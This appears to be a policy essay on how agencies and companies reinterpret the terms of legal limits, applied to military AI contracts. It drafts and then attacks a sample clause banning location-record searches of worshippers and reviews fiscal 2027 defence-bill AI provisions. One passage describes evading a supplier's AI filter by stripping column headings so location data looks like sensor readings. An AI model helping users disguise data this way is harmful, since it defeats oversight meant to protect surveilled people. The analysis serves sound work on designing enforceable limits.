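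Under a British law of 1985, a parent company had to include its subsidiaries' debts in its own accounts. A subsidiary was a firm in which the parent owned more than half the equity or controlled who sat on the board. Companies therefore set up firms in which the parent and a bank each held half the shares and appointed half the directors, but the parent's directors had two votes each. The parent won every vote, and the debts stayed off its books. In 1989 Parliament adopted a broader test, based on whether the parent actually exercised control. Companies then switched to equal joint ventures and claimed that neither partner exercised control over them.

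The comparison is loose because those companies rearranged their affairs to fall outside the words, while the NSA and the CIA mostly did what they had already wanted to do and redefined the words to fit. It is much closer on what happens to broad principles. McBarnet found that people subject to a principle ask for guidance, and that each answer gives them a new boundary to work up to. When British judges struck down one tax scheme, they said its circular transactions were "all over by lunch" and had no business purpose. Advisers then stretched out the timetable of later schemes and made sure the minutes recorded a business purpose.

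The same thing happened in the torture memos. Levin remarked that severe physical suffering had to last for some time, and Bradbury used that remark to justify approving waterboarding.

The interrogation rules also complicate McBarnet's finding that precise rules are especially easy to avoid. The Army field manual is precise, yet it leaves lawyers less room than the word "severe" did. The manual lists what interrogators may do, so anything the drafter forgot is banned, whereas a tax rule lists what is taxed, so anything left out is untaxed.

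### "Can we" and "should we"

American intelligence agencies may not share the attitude McBarnet describes. Schlanger's (2014) *Intelligence Legalism and the National Security Agency's Civil Liberties Gap* argues that the NSA takes its rules very seriously, and that this is part of the problem. "Intelligence legalism" has three features: substantive rules with the status of law, some limited enforcement by courts, and powerful lawyers. Schlanger credits it with correcting the lawless surveillance that preceded the reforms of the late 1970s. But it leads officials to ask whether they can lawfully do something and to neglect whether they should.

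Schlanger's shorter essay in Just Security, *The Problem With Legalism in the Surveillance State*, adds that a lawyer's approval often substitutes for a policy justification. Court review can make reform harder, because defenders cite it as proof that a programme is appropriate as well as legal. At the time, more than a dozen offices worked on compliance or civil liberties, but only two considered what the policy should be.

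Just Security's reply, *The Surveillance State’s Legalism Isn’t About Morals, It’s About Manipulating the Rules*, rejects the premise that the agencies follow rules out of conviction. After the September 2001 attacks, President Bush authorised STELLARWIND, a secret programme that gathered Americans' domestic and international communications, before lawyers had examined it. Attorney General John Ashcroft reportedly certified it as legal on the day he learned of it. The White House then picked John Yoo to write the legal analysis, which nobody at the NSA could read. The essay also recalls that when senators asked Deputy Attorney General James Cole about a draft of the USA FREEDOM Act in December 2013, he said that whether it would limit the NSA would "depend on how the court interprets any number of the provisions".

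Each account fits some of the cases. Section 702 largely fits Schlanger's account of legalism, because its audits and compliance rates do not address whether searches for Americans should require a warrant. The torture memos fit the reply better, since officials wanted a particular answer and Yoo supplied it. But even there the lawyers were not only a smokescreen, because Goldsmith withdrew the memo and Philbin and Comey fought its successors.

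A contract that permits "all lawful uses" makes legality the only test of whether a use is allowed. Anthropic's two limits were an attempt to settle in advance whether some lawful uses should be allowed.

### When procedures count as proof

Judges can adopt a self-serving reading of a rule instead of correcting it. *When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) examines how employers responded to American antidiscrimination law, which is vague about what compliance requires. Employers created grievance procedures and antiharassment policies, and judges gradually came to treat the existence of these procedures as evidence that no discrimination had occurred. The paper calls this "legal endogeneity" because the organisations under the law shape what it means. In a random sample of 1,024 federal opinions from 1965 to 1999, this deference grew over time. It was most likely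 when plaintiffs had little power and when judges had to rule on something unobservable, such as an employer's intent.

*When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) found that employers were much more likely to win if the judge relied on these procedures without asking whether they worked. *Let’s Talk* (2019), a review of Edelman's later book, identifies three contributing factors: ambiguous law, a lack of clear measures of outcome, and legal intermediaries. Most of the disputes over surveillance and AI have all three.

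In two of those disputes, safeguards helped justify a permissive reading of the limit. Judge Eagan treated the NSA's strict rules for searching phone records as compensation for a loose standard for obtaining them. Bradbury argued that nobody could think the interrogators intended severe suffering, partly because the CIA had medical staff standing by. California's SB 53 makes the constrained party's role in setting the terms part of the law, by having each AI company write the safety framework that the state then enforces.

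But judges did not always defer. Bates looked at what the NSA's filters let through and rejected the claim that the agency acquired domestic messages unintentionally. The Second Circuit ruled against the phone records programme even though it had the same internal rules that had impressed Eagan. Many of the disputes in the table never reached a judge, so the theory explains the surveillance court better than it explains arms control.

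Internal controls may reduce violations regardless of how judges view them. Krawiec's *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* found little evidence that they do so in companies, but the FBI's error rate fell between rounds of reviews, at least for the searches it logged.

### Who fills the gaps

Economists start from the fact that no contract can cover everything. In *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, the published version of his Nobel lecture, Hart (2017) asks who has the right to decide matters that a contract leaves out. He calls this the residual control right and argues that it belongs to whoever owns the asset.

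Hart's example is a power plant built next to a coal mine. The plant needs pure coal, but coal can contain many impurities and the contract does not define "purity". Ten years later, the problem turns out to be ash. The mine may be within its rights to deliver ashy coal, which is cheaper to dig, and it can demand a high price for anything better because the plant has no other supplier. Economists call this hold-up. The plant could protect itself by buying the mine or by being built between several mines.

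"Surveillance" has the same weakness as "purity", because nobody can list in advance every search that might count. The theory suggests that who controls the running software matters more than the wording. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon did with Claude, so the Pentagon decided the cases the wording left open. OpenAI says it controls its own filters, which would let it decide some of those cases itself, whereas Google has reportedly agreed to adjust its filters on request. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes draft procurement rules under which vendors would grant the government irrevocable rights to any lawful use. Such a rule would settle who decides before anyone had negotiated a definition.

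Hold-up also makes the Pentagon's position easier to understand. The Pentagon had built Claude into several military systems and did not want to depend on one supplier's permission. By signing with eight companies, it did roughly what Hart's power plant does when it locates between several mines.

The theory is less useful for explaining deception. Hart's formal models assume that both sides can see what the contract left out and will bargain over it, but callers could not bargain over a secret meaning of "relevant". The mine in his example also fills a real gap in the contract rather than replacing an agreed meaning. According to VoxEU, Hart largely moved on from residual control rights after a critique by the economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole. The simpler point that somebody ends up deciding what a text leaves open does not depend on a formal theory.

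*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) points out that people normally rely on law and culture to supply the missing terms of a contract. A restaurant owner who disputes the meaning of "fuel" can call witnesses from the trade, but in a classified programme, few people outside the agency know that a term is missing.

### Ordinary interpretation or something worse

Defenders of these readings can fairly say that specialised definitions, such as those of "target" and "bulk", are normal and often useful. Lawyers also disagreed in good faith about some of the boldest readings. Barnett and Harper argued in *Why NSA’s Bulk Data Seizures Are Illegal and Unconstitutional* that the phone records programme contradicted the plain meaning of Section 215. But Shane noted in *The NSA and the Legal Regime for Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* that serious commentators were far from unanimous about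 the NSA's programmes and that lower courts had reached conflicting decisions.

This is a good defence of a definition that the other side could read before relying on the word, but not of a secret one like the 2002 meaning of "severe".

Old terms also have to be applied to new circumstances. The negotiators of 1972 could not have described the lasers of 1985, and Congress wrote FISA long before brokers sold phone location data. But new circumstances are as good a reason to reopen an agreement as to reinterpret it, and a government can also leave one openly, as the second President Bush did with the ABM Treaty. Adjustments to new circumstances have also tended to favour the agencies. Schlanger wrote in Just Security that Executive Order 12333 had gained no new substantive protections for civil liberties in more than three decades, despite enormous changes in the scope of surveillance.

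Negotiators often need ambiguity to reach agreement. The Geneva draft paired "judgment" with "control" because each camp wanted its own word, and a demand for exact definitions might have ended the talks. When negotiators deliberately leave a term open, each side hopes to win the argument over its meaning later, and neither can complain of betrayal if the other tries to do the same. The bargain is fairer when both have a similar chance of winning. Every party to an arms treaty interprets it for itself, so each benefits somewhat from the vagueness. Under a contract for AI on a classified network, however, only the customer runs the searches, so the vagueness almost always favours the customer.

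A vague rule can restrain people if they fear the enforcer. One British accounting regulator compared his board to "a cross-eyed javelin thrower" who might not win but would keep the crowd on edge. Yet McBarnet found that the panel enforcing the new rules had never used its broadest power against creative compliance, partly because a defeat in court could have ruined the panel. The AI companies are in a weaker position because their main sanction is to end a contract they want to keep.

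The hardest objection to answer is that most of the cases in the table became known through a leak, a lawsuit or a public quarrel. When both sides understand a word the same way for decades, there is no memo or hearing about it. Jotwell's review of Schlanger's article describes the NSA as "not a rogue enterprise" but an agency committed to legal compliance, and most of its daily decisions probably involve no strained reading of anything. The table therefore cannot show how often constrained parties redefine terms. It also omits readings that remain secret, which biases it in the other direction, and nobody outside the agencies can tell which bias is larger.

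### Terms that held

Some limits have kept their meaning, including the "specific selection term" that Congress required for business records in 2015, the 2024 ban on "about" collection, and the 2015 interrogation law. No public reinterpretation like the 2002 memo appears to have followed the interrogation law.

In each case an auditor can check compliance against a fact, such as the address on an email or an entry in a list, without deciding what anyone intended. Congress also put each limit into a statute, so the agency could not remove it alone. Similarly, in employment law, Krieger and colleagues cite research showing that agreements with goals and timetables for hiring and promotion increased the number of women and minorities in management, while diversity training did little. Hart describes start-up contracts that give a venture capitalist control of the board if earnings fall below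 a set level, a condition far easier to verify than whether a machine outperforms people at "most economically valuable work".

The ABM Treaty's ban on testing in space held, even though its wording was open to dispute, because Moscow and the Senate could see what the administration was doing and penalize it.

Three statutes and a treaty are not much evidence, and the statutes are fairly recent. An agency could also have reinterpreted one of them in secret. A term can also keep its meaning without achieving its purpose. The NSA used specific selection terms and still obtained hundreds of millions of call records a year.

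## How to write limits on AI use that are harder to redefine

An AI contract, like the limits that held, can let an inspector check compliance against facts, but a one-line ban will not do that.

In an invented example with invented numbers, a military intelligence unit has bought 50 million location records from about a million phones in one American city over one month. A foreign suspect prayed at a mosque there one Friday. An analyst asks an AI model to list every phone that was at the mosque that month, with the address where each one spends the night. The list can be used to identify 400 people.

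The only limit in the supplier's contract is that the unit "shall not intentionally use the system for surveillance of Americans". The unit's lawyer clears the search in a few minutes, using much the same arguments that critics of OpenAI's contract foresaw. The lawyer argues that searching records the unit already owns is not surveillance, that finding Americans was not the purpose, and that the records identify phones, not people. The supplier might persuade a court to reject all these arguments, but will probably never hear about the search.

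### Choosing the words

Defining key terms in the agreement itself counters the lawyer's first argument. If the agreement defines "surveillance" to include searching records the unit already holds, the unit cannot use a narrower meaning from FISA or claim that surveillance ended when it bought the data. Similarly, a 2026 bill before the U.S. Congress defines "autonomous weapon system" in its own text, so the Pentagon could not narrow the term by revising its own directive.

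The definition also has to specify whom the limit protects. *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts*, written by a former CIA lawyer, points out that OpenAI's phrase "U.S. persons and nationals" leaves out undocumented immigrants and foreigners in the country temporarily. Some of the 400 worshippers may well belong to these groups.

Careless drafting can defeat a definition. Section 1635 of the U.S. *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the defence authorisation bill that a Senate committee approved in June, defines "advanced disclosure" of software flaws, but its rule restricts "advance disclosure". A judge would probably forgive that slip. A bigger problem is that the section defines "covered companies" but never uses the term, and its rule refers instead to "any procured company", which the section does not define.

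The unit's second argument depends on the word "intentionally". A drafter can replace it with an act or effect that a log would show, for example by banning any search that returns the people who were at a place of worship, whatever the analyst wanted to learn. This will cover some honest mistakes, so intent should affect the penalty instead of the scope of the ban. An analyst who ran the search by accident would have to delete the results and report the search, while one who ran it on purpose would lose access. The drafter still has to pick the right act, because a ban on "listing" worshippers would not stop the model from giving each of them a risk score.

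Many limits refer to laws or policies that the constrained party can rewrite. Citing each rule as it stood on a fixed date prevents that, but it also excludes later protections. If Congress banned purchases of location data in 2028, the constrained party would have to obey, but the supplier could not treat a violation as a breach of a contract tied to the law of 2027. The contract can solve this by counting later changes only if they forbid more. Under either approach, the constrained party can still reinterpret the text. Government lawyers decided that everyone's phone records were "relevant" under Section 215 without any change to its wording.

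A closed list of permitted uses, like the one in the Army's interrogation manual, also rules out uses the drafter didn't think to forbid. No list could name everything a general AI model can do, so the drafter would have to limit the list to uses of sensitive data. The unit could use the model for any lawful purpose, but could apply it to Americans' location records only for a few listed reasons. One vague reason would defeat the purpose of the list. If "force protection", meaning the safety of troops and bases, were listed, the unit could probably justify the mosque search.

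Numbers leave less to argue about than "mass" or "bulk", provided they measure the right thing. The 2015 phone records reform restricted how a request began but not how many records came back, so a cap on the mosque search should count the people it returns. The unit might then split one search into several, so the cap also needs to add up results across analysts and days. Section 1634 of the U.S. Senate committee's bill, which would make large AI contractors report security incidents, guards against similar splitting. It applies to companies with at least $100 million in Pentagon AI contracts and at least $1 billion in AI research spending over three years. The bill adds a company's contracts together and counts the research spending of firms under common control. It also covers a contractor that uses a model from another developer that meets the research spending threshold. Even if the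 cap adds up results, the unit may treat any search below it as approved.

Worked examples annexed to the contract make a strained reading harder to defend because the reading has to fit them. An annex might forbid the mosque search and permit the unit to track the phones of its own drivers. Courts should give such examples weight because they are specific. But the unit's lawyer will look for differences between the example and the real search, or argue that the drafter left a case out on purpose, so the annex should state that it is not exhaustive.

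A contract also needs to settle which party benefits when it is unclear whether a use is allowed. The former CIA lawyer points out that a customer does not breach a "lawful purposes" clause by doing something only arguably illegal, and that few national security practices are clearly illegal. Doubt therefore favours the customer under such a clause, but a contract can reverse this by treating a disputed use as forbidden until someone decides whether it is allowed. If the unit judges for itself whether doubt exists, it will rarely find any, so a written question from the supplier or an auditor should be enough to trigger the rule. The decision also needs a short deadline, or the supplier could block lawful work by asking questions.

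### Who decides, and how anyone finds out

Good wording will not help much if the unit's own lawyer always decides what it means. The parties could appoint an outside arbiter, such as a retired judge with a security clearance, for a fixed term. OpenAI and Microsoft did something similar when they agreed to have an expert panel verify AGI. An arbiter for a military agreement would be less independent, because the executive branch grants security clearances and can withdraw them. Federal agencies can also enter binding arbitration only within their own guidelines, so the Pentagon might accept only advisory rulings. An auditor who checks facts without ruling on what the terms mean would be easier to accept, but the unit could agree with every number in the audit and still deny that it had conducted surveillance.

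A duty to disclose legal interpretations would help keep the unit from relying on secret ones. Laperruque notes that the executive branch has never published its reasons for thinking that its data purchases comply with the Fourth Amendment, and that no independent court has reviewed them. A supplier that signs an "all lawful uses" contract therefore accepts a legal theory it may not have seen. The contract could require the unit to show the supplier's cleared staff any interpretation it relies on, and bar the unit from defending a search with an interpretation it withheld. The unit might still disclose a summary too vague to be useful.

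Disclosure rules and auditors depend on usage logs. A useful log would automatically record each search, with the data source, the number of people in the results and the permitted use the analyst claimed. It should not depend on staff recognising that they have run a search, since the FBI failed to count searches its staff made with a drop-down filter. The log would sit on the unit's classified network, where someone could alter it, so the unit could send the auditor a daily cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the log. The auditor could detect later changes to entries because the hash would no longer match, but could not use it to find searches that the system never logged.

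The supplier could also run a filter that blocks answers listing more than a set number of phones. This would stop a search before lawyers could argue over whether the ban covered it, but the supplier would then be deciding what the ban meant, and its mistakes could delay lawful work. Users could also disguise the data, for example by deleting the column headings so that location records might look like readings from factory sensors. The former CIA lawyer favours letting suppliers review novel uses and withdraw the product from bad ones. That would deal with cases nobody foresaw, but only if the supplier learned of them, and it comes close to the veto that Hegseth said no vendor would have.

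Procurement law gives a supplier little power to stop work. Under an ordinary federal contract, a supplier that thinks the government is in breach files a claim with the contracting officer, a government employee, and can then appeal to a board or to the Court of Federal Claims. The standard disputes clause generally requires the supplier to keep working in the meantime, and one that stops risks default. The government can end almost any contract for its own convenience if it pays for the work done and certain costs, but the supplier has no matching right. A supplier that wins its claim will usually get money, which is little help if it wanted to stop a search that caused it no financial loss.

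The "other transaction" agreements that OpenAI signed leave these matters to negotiation, so a supplier can ask for an express right to suspend service. A right to suspend one function, such as searches of location records, is more credible than a right to terminate the whole contract, because the supplier would risk less money by using it and soldiers would not lose a tool they needed for something else. The contract should state what triggers a suspension and that suspending is not a breach. Officials may cite NSPM-11, President Trump's June memorandum on AI vendors, to refuse both these terms and supplier-run filters.

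### A fuller clause for the mosque search

A rewritten clause might combine these techniques as follows. The wording and numbers are invented.

1. The unit shall not use the system to process covered records about covered people, whatever its purpose, except as paragraph 3 permits.
2. "Covered records" are records from phones, apps, vehicles or payment systems that show where people went, what they read or bought, or whom they contacted, and anything derived from those records. It does not matter who gathered them, whether the unit holds a copy or whether they carry names. "Covered people" are everyone in the United States, and US citizens and permanent residents anywhere. "Process" includes search, sort, match, score and summarise.
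3. The unit may use the system to locate its own staff and equipment, to find a person named in a court order, or, for up to 72 hours, to find people in immediate danger of death.
4. A search for people outside the unit shall not return more than 25 covered people per case. The unit shall not divide a case to stay below this number.
5. References to laws and policies mean those in force on 1 January 2027. Later changes count only if they forbid more.
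6. The annexed examples bind both parties but are not exhaustive. Example 1: the unit shall not list the phones present at a place of worship, even to find one foreign suspect.
7. If the supplier or the auditor asks in writing whether paragraph 3 permits a use, the unit shall stop that use until the arbiter answers. The arbiter shall answer within 72 hours.
8. The system shall log every search automatically, and the auditor may read the log. The unit shall not rely on an interpretation that it has withheld from the supplier's cleared staff.
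9. The supplier may block searches that breach paragraphs 1 to 4. If the arbiter finds a breach, the supplier may suspend all searches of covered records. Neither step breaches this contract.

| The unit's argument | Under the short ban | Under the rewritten clause |
|---|---|---|
| It already owned the records | Might succeed, because "surveillance" is undefined | Fails, because "process" includes searching |
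| It was looking for one foreign suspect | Might succeed, because of "intentionally" | Fails, because purpose does not matter and Example 1 covers the case |
| The records carry no names | Might succeed | Fails under paragraph 2 |
| Some worshippers are foreign students | Probably succeeds for those students | Fails, because the clause protects everyone in the country |
| A new policy says such searches are not surveillance | Might help the unit | Fails, because only stricter changes count |

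### Attacking the rewrite

A determined lawyer would probably start with the exception for people in danger. Suppose someone has threatened the mosque online. The lawyer argues that all 400 worshippers are in immediate danger of death, so the unit may search for them. The unit then gets round the cap by opening 16 cases of 25 people each and calling each one a separate rescue. Paragraph 4 forbids dividing a case but does not define "case".

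The supplier could reasonably reply that sixteen emergencies at one address in one afternoon would stand out in the log, that the unit could warn the worshippers by telephoning the mosque, and that Example 1 forbids the list. But Example 1 describes a search for a suspect, not a rescue, so the lawyer could argue that it doesn't apply, and the unit would have its 400 addresses before the arbiter ruled. A better draft would require the arbiter's approval for a second emergency search at the same place.

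The supplier's lawyer could stretch the text too, by arguing that a search for one person named in a court order "processes" the movements of a million people, because the model may have to scan all 50 million records. Paragraph 4 allows such a search because it counts only the people the search returns. The drafter has therefore accepted that a record that software scans and discards matters less than one it reports. Intelligence agencies rely on much the same distinction when they deny collecting data in bulk. A usable clause can hardly avoid this distinction, but the unit can then keep the whole archive.

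The contract's biggest weakness is that it limits use of the model but not use of the records. The unit could use ordinary database software to find every phone that was at a mosque on a given day, remove the locations and ask the model to research 400 names. Paragraph 2 covers the names because they are derived from location records, but the supplier's filter would receive only a list of names. The unit could also switch to another company's model or ask another part of the Pentagon to run the search.

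### Contract and statute

A statute could forbid the mosque search no matter which software the unit used. It would be public, and the Pentagon could not waive or amend it in a private negotiation unless Congress allowed it to. Congress could also let the worshippers sue, whereas people who are not party to a government contract can rarely enforce it. The former CIA lawyer wants new statutes on government use of AI for reasons like these, but thought Republicans in Congress would resist limits on a Republican administration.

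A contract is quicker than a statute, and a company can insist on limits that Congress would never pass. The contract can also include technical controls that depend on the supplier's cooperation. A statute can ban a use of AI while a contract requires the supplier to keep the logs that would reveal it.

But a statute is no harder to redefine than a contract if its key terms are equally vague. Congress now regulates military AI mainly through the annual defence bill. According to LawAI, a research group on AI law, the Act for fiscal 2026 mostly created procedures, including a steering committee on advanced AI and a standard way to assess the Pentagon's models. The bill for fiscal 2027 went further and proposed limits on use.

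### The defence bill for fiscal 2027

In October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared a bill the full House had passed with a Senate bill that had only cleared committee. The Senate had failed to take up its bill on 14 July, when the vote was 50 to 46 and 60 votes were needed (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026).

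The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a new text, appeared on 8 December. It has a section on a joint explanatory statement, which usually accompanies a compromise between the two chambers. Responsible Statecraft's *Bombshell* (2026) reported the same day that measures on integration between the United States and Israel were no longer in the bill. The negotiators may also have changed or dropped the AI limits in the Senate committee's June version, so those limits are best treated as proposals.

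The June version would make the Pentagon "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase from its own weapons directive. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reported that this version would essentially ban AI from applying lethal force without such judgment. The bill does not define the phrase. But according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), it does require a weapon to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or shut it down, and keep records of the data and logic it used to select targets.

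These features are an improvement because inspectors can check for them, but they describe the machine, not the person's judgment. The tank-hunting drone could have a working recall button and complete records even if the officer who launched it knew almost nothing about who was in the fields. A rule that a weapon must "allow" supervision also does not clearly require anyone to supervise it. Tsotniashvili, one of the experts Small Wars Journal quoted, called the provision a step forward but warned that without ways to hold people accountable, it might succeed only in "preserving the appearance of human control".

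Other parts of the framework have similar strengths and weaknesses. The Arms Control Association reports that the bill would turn the directive's senior review into law and create a repository for failures and near misses. The bill would also require weapons to comply with "Department of Defense policy", which the department can rewrite. The Pentagon's operational test office would have to check that the weapons work in realistic conditions, but the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The framework also urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

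The ban on using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon" is much harder to redefine because it names one act and has no adjective to reinterpret. It is also narrow, because it would let the Pentagon use AI to choose the targets. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed a separate bill to forbid that.

The surveillance limit is harder to assess because reports of it differ. Bloomberg Law described a ban on using the technology to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States, while NOTUS described one on tracking "constitutionally protected groups or individuals". Either version might cover the mosque search, but the second would leave room to argue about who counts as protected. The Arms Control Association found the committee's text less specific on domestic surveillance than rival Democratic proposals.

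Several senators had offered their own weapons bills in June. Adam Schiff's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), has a definitions section. Mark Kelly's bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4682* (2026), would set requirements for human judgment. The committee took substantial parts of its text from a bill that Kelly had written with Representative Suhas Subramanyam.

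The House committee's version would instead order the Pentagon to revise the directive to cover mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The directive could then cover software that generates target lists, which most definitions of an autonomous weapon leave out. But the Pentagon would write the new rules for itself. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, welcomed Congress's interest but found that important gaps in the protection of civilians remained.

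### Objections to strict limits

Rigid rules fail in cases nobody foresaw. If a building collapsed with 400 people inside, the cap of 25 would stop the unit from using the model to find most of their phones. Technology also changes quickly, and Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that a policy on military AI may be out of date within six months.

A contract needs a way to make exceptions, but the unit should not control it. The arbiter could lift the cap for one named emergency, with the permission lapsing after three days. Section 1635 of the U.S. Senate committee's bill has a looser exception, which lets the Secretary of Defense waive a rule on buying information technology by certifying in writing to Congress that a purchase is "required in the national interest". The certificate creates a record, but officials could make that claim about almost any purchase. Scheduled reviews can deal with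 new technology, but each one gives the stronger party another chance to weaken the limit.

Secrecy is a harder problem. The Pentagon cannot publish a list of its searches without alerting its targets. But it could publish totals, as the intelligence agencies already do for searches about Americans under Section 702. A yearly count of emergency searches, people appearing in the results, and disputes would reveal little about any operation. The public would still have to trust the auditor to judge whether the emergencies were real.

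Another objection is that a supplier has no democratic authority to limit what the armed forces do. Laperruque, who is sympathetic to the limits, argues that public debate, rather than opaque contracts, should settle such questions. That is a good reason to prefer a statute. Until Congress passes one, the government can still buy elsewhere, as it did after the break with Anthropic, though this is less reassuring if the few capable suppliers all insist on the same terms. Suppliers could reduce the problem by publishing their clauses and letting each one lapse if Congress legislates on the same use.

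The stronger party may also refuse, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic's much simpler terms. A supplier that cannot get the whole clause should probably give up breadth before precision. A ban on listing people by place of worship, with an automatic count of such searches, would protect the 400 worshippers better than a ban on "mass surveillance" that the Pentagon alone interprets. It would also be easier for the Pentagon to accept, because it rules out little else. The supplier would then have to publicly acknowledge everything the narrow ban doesn't cover.
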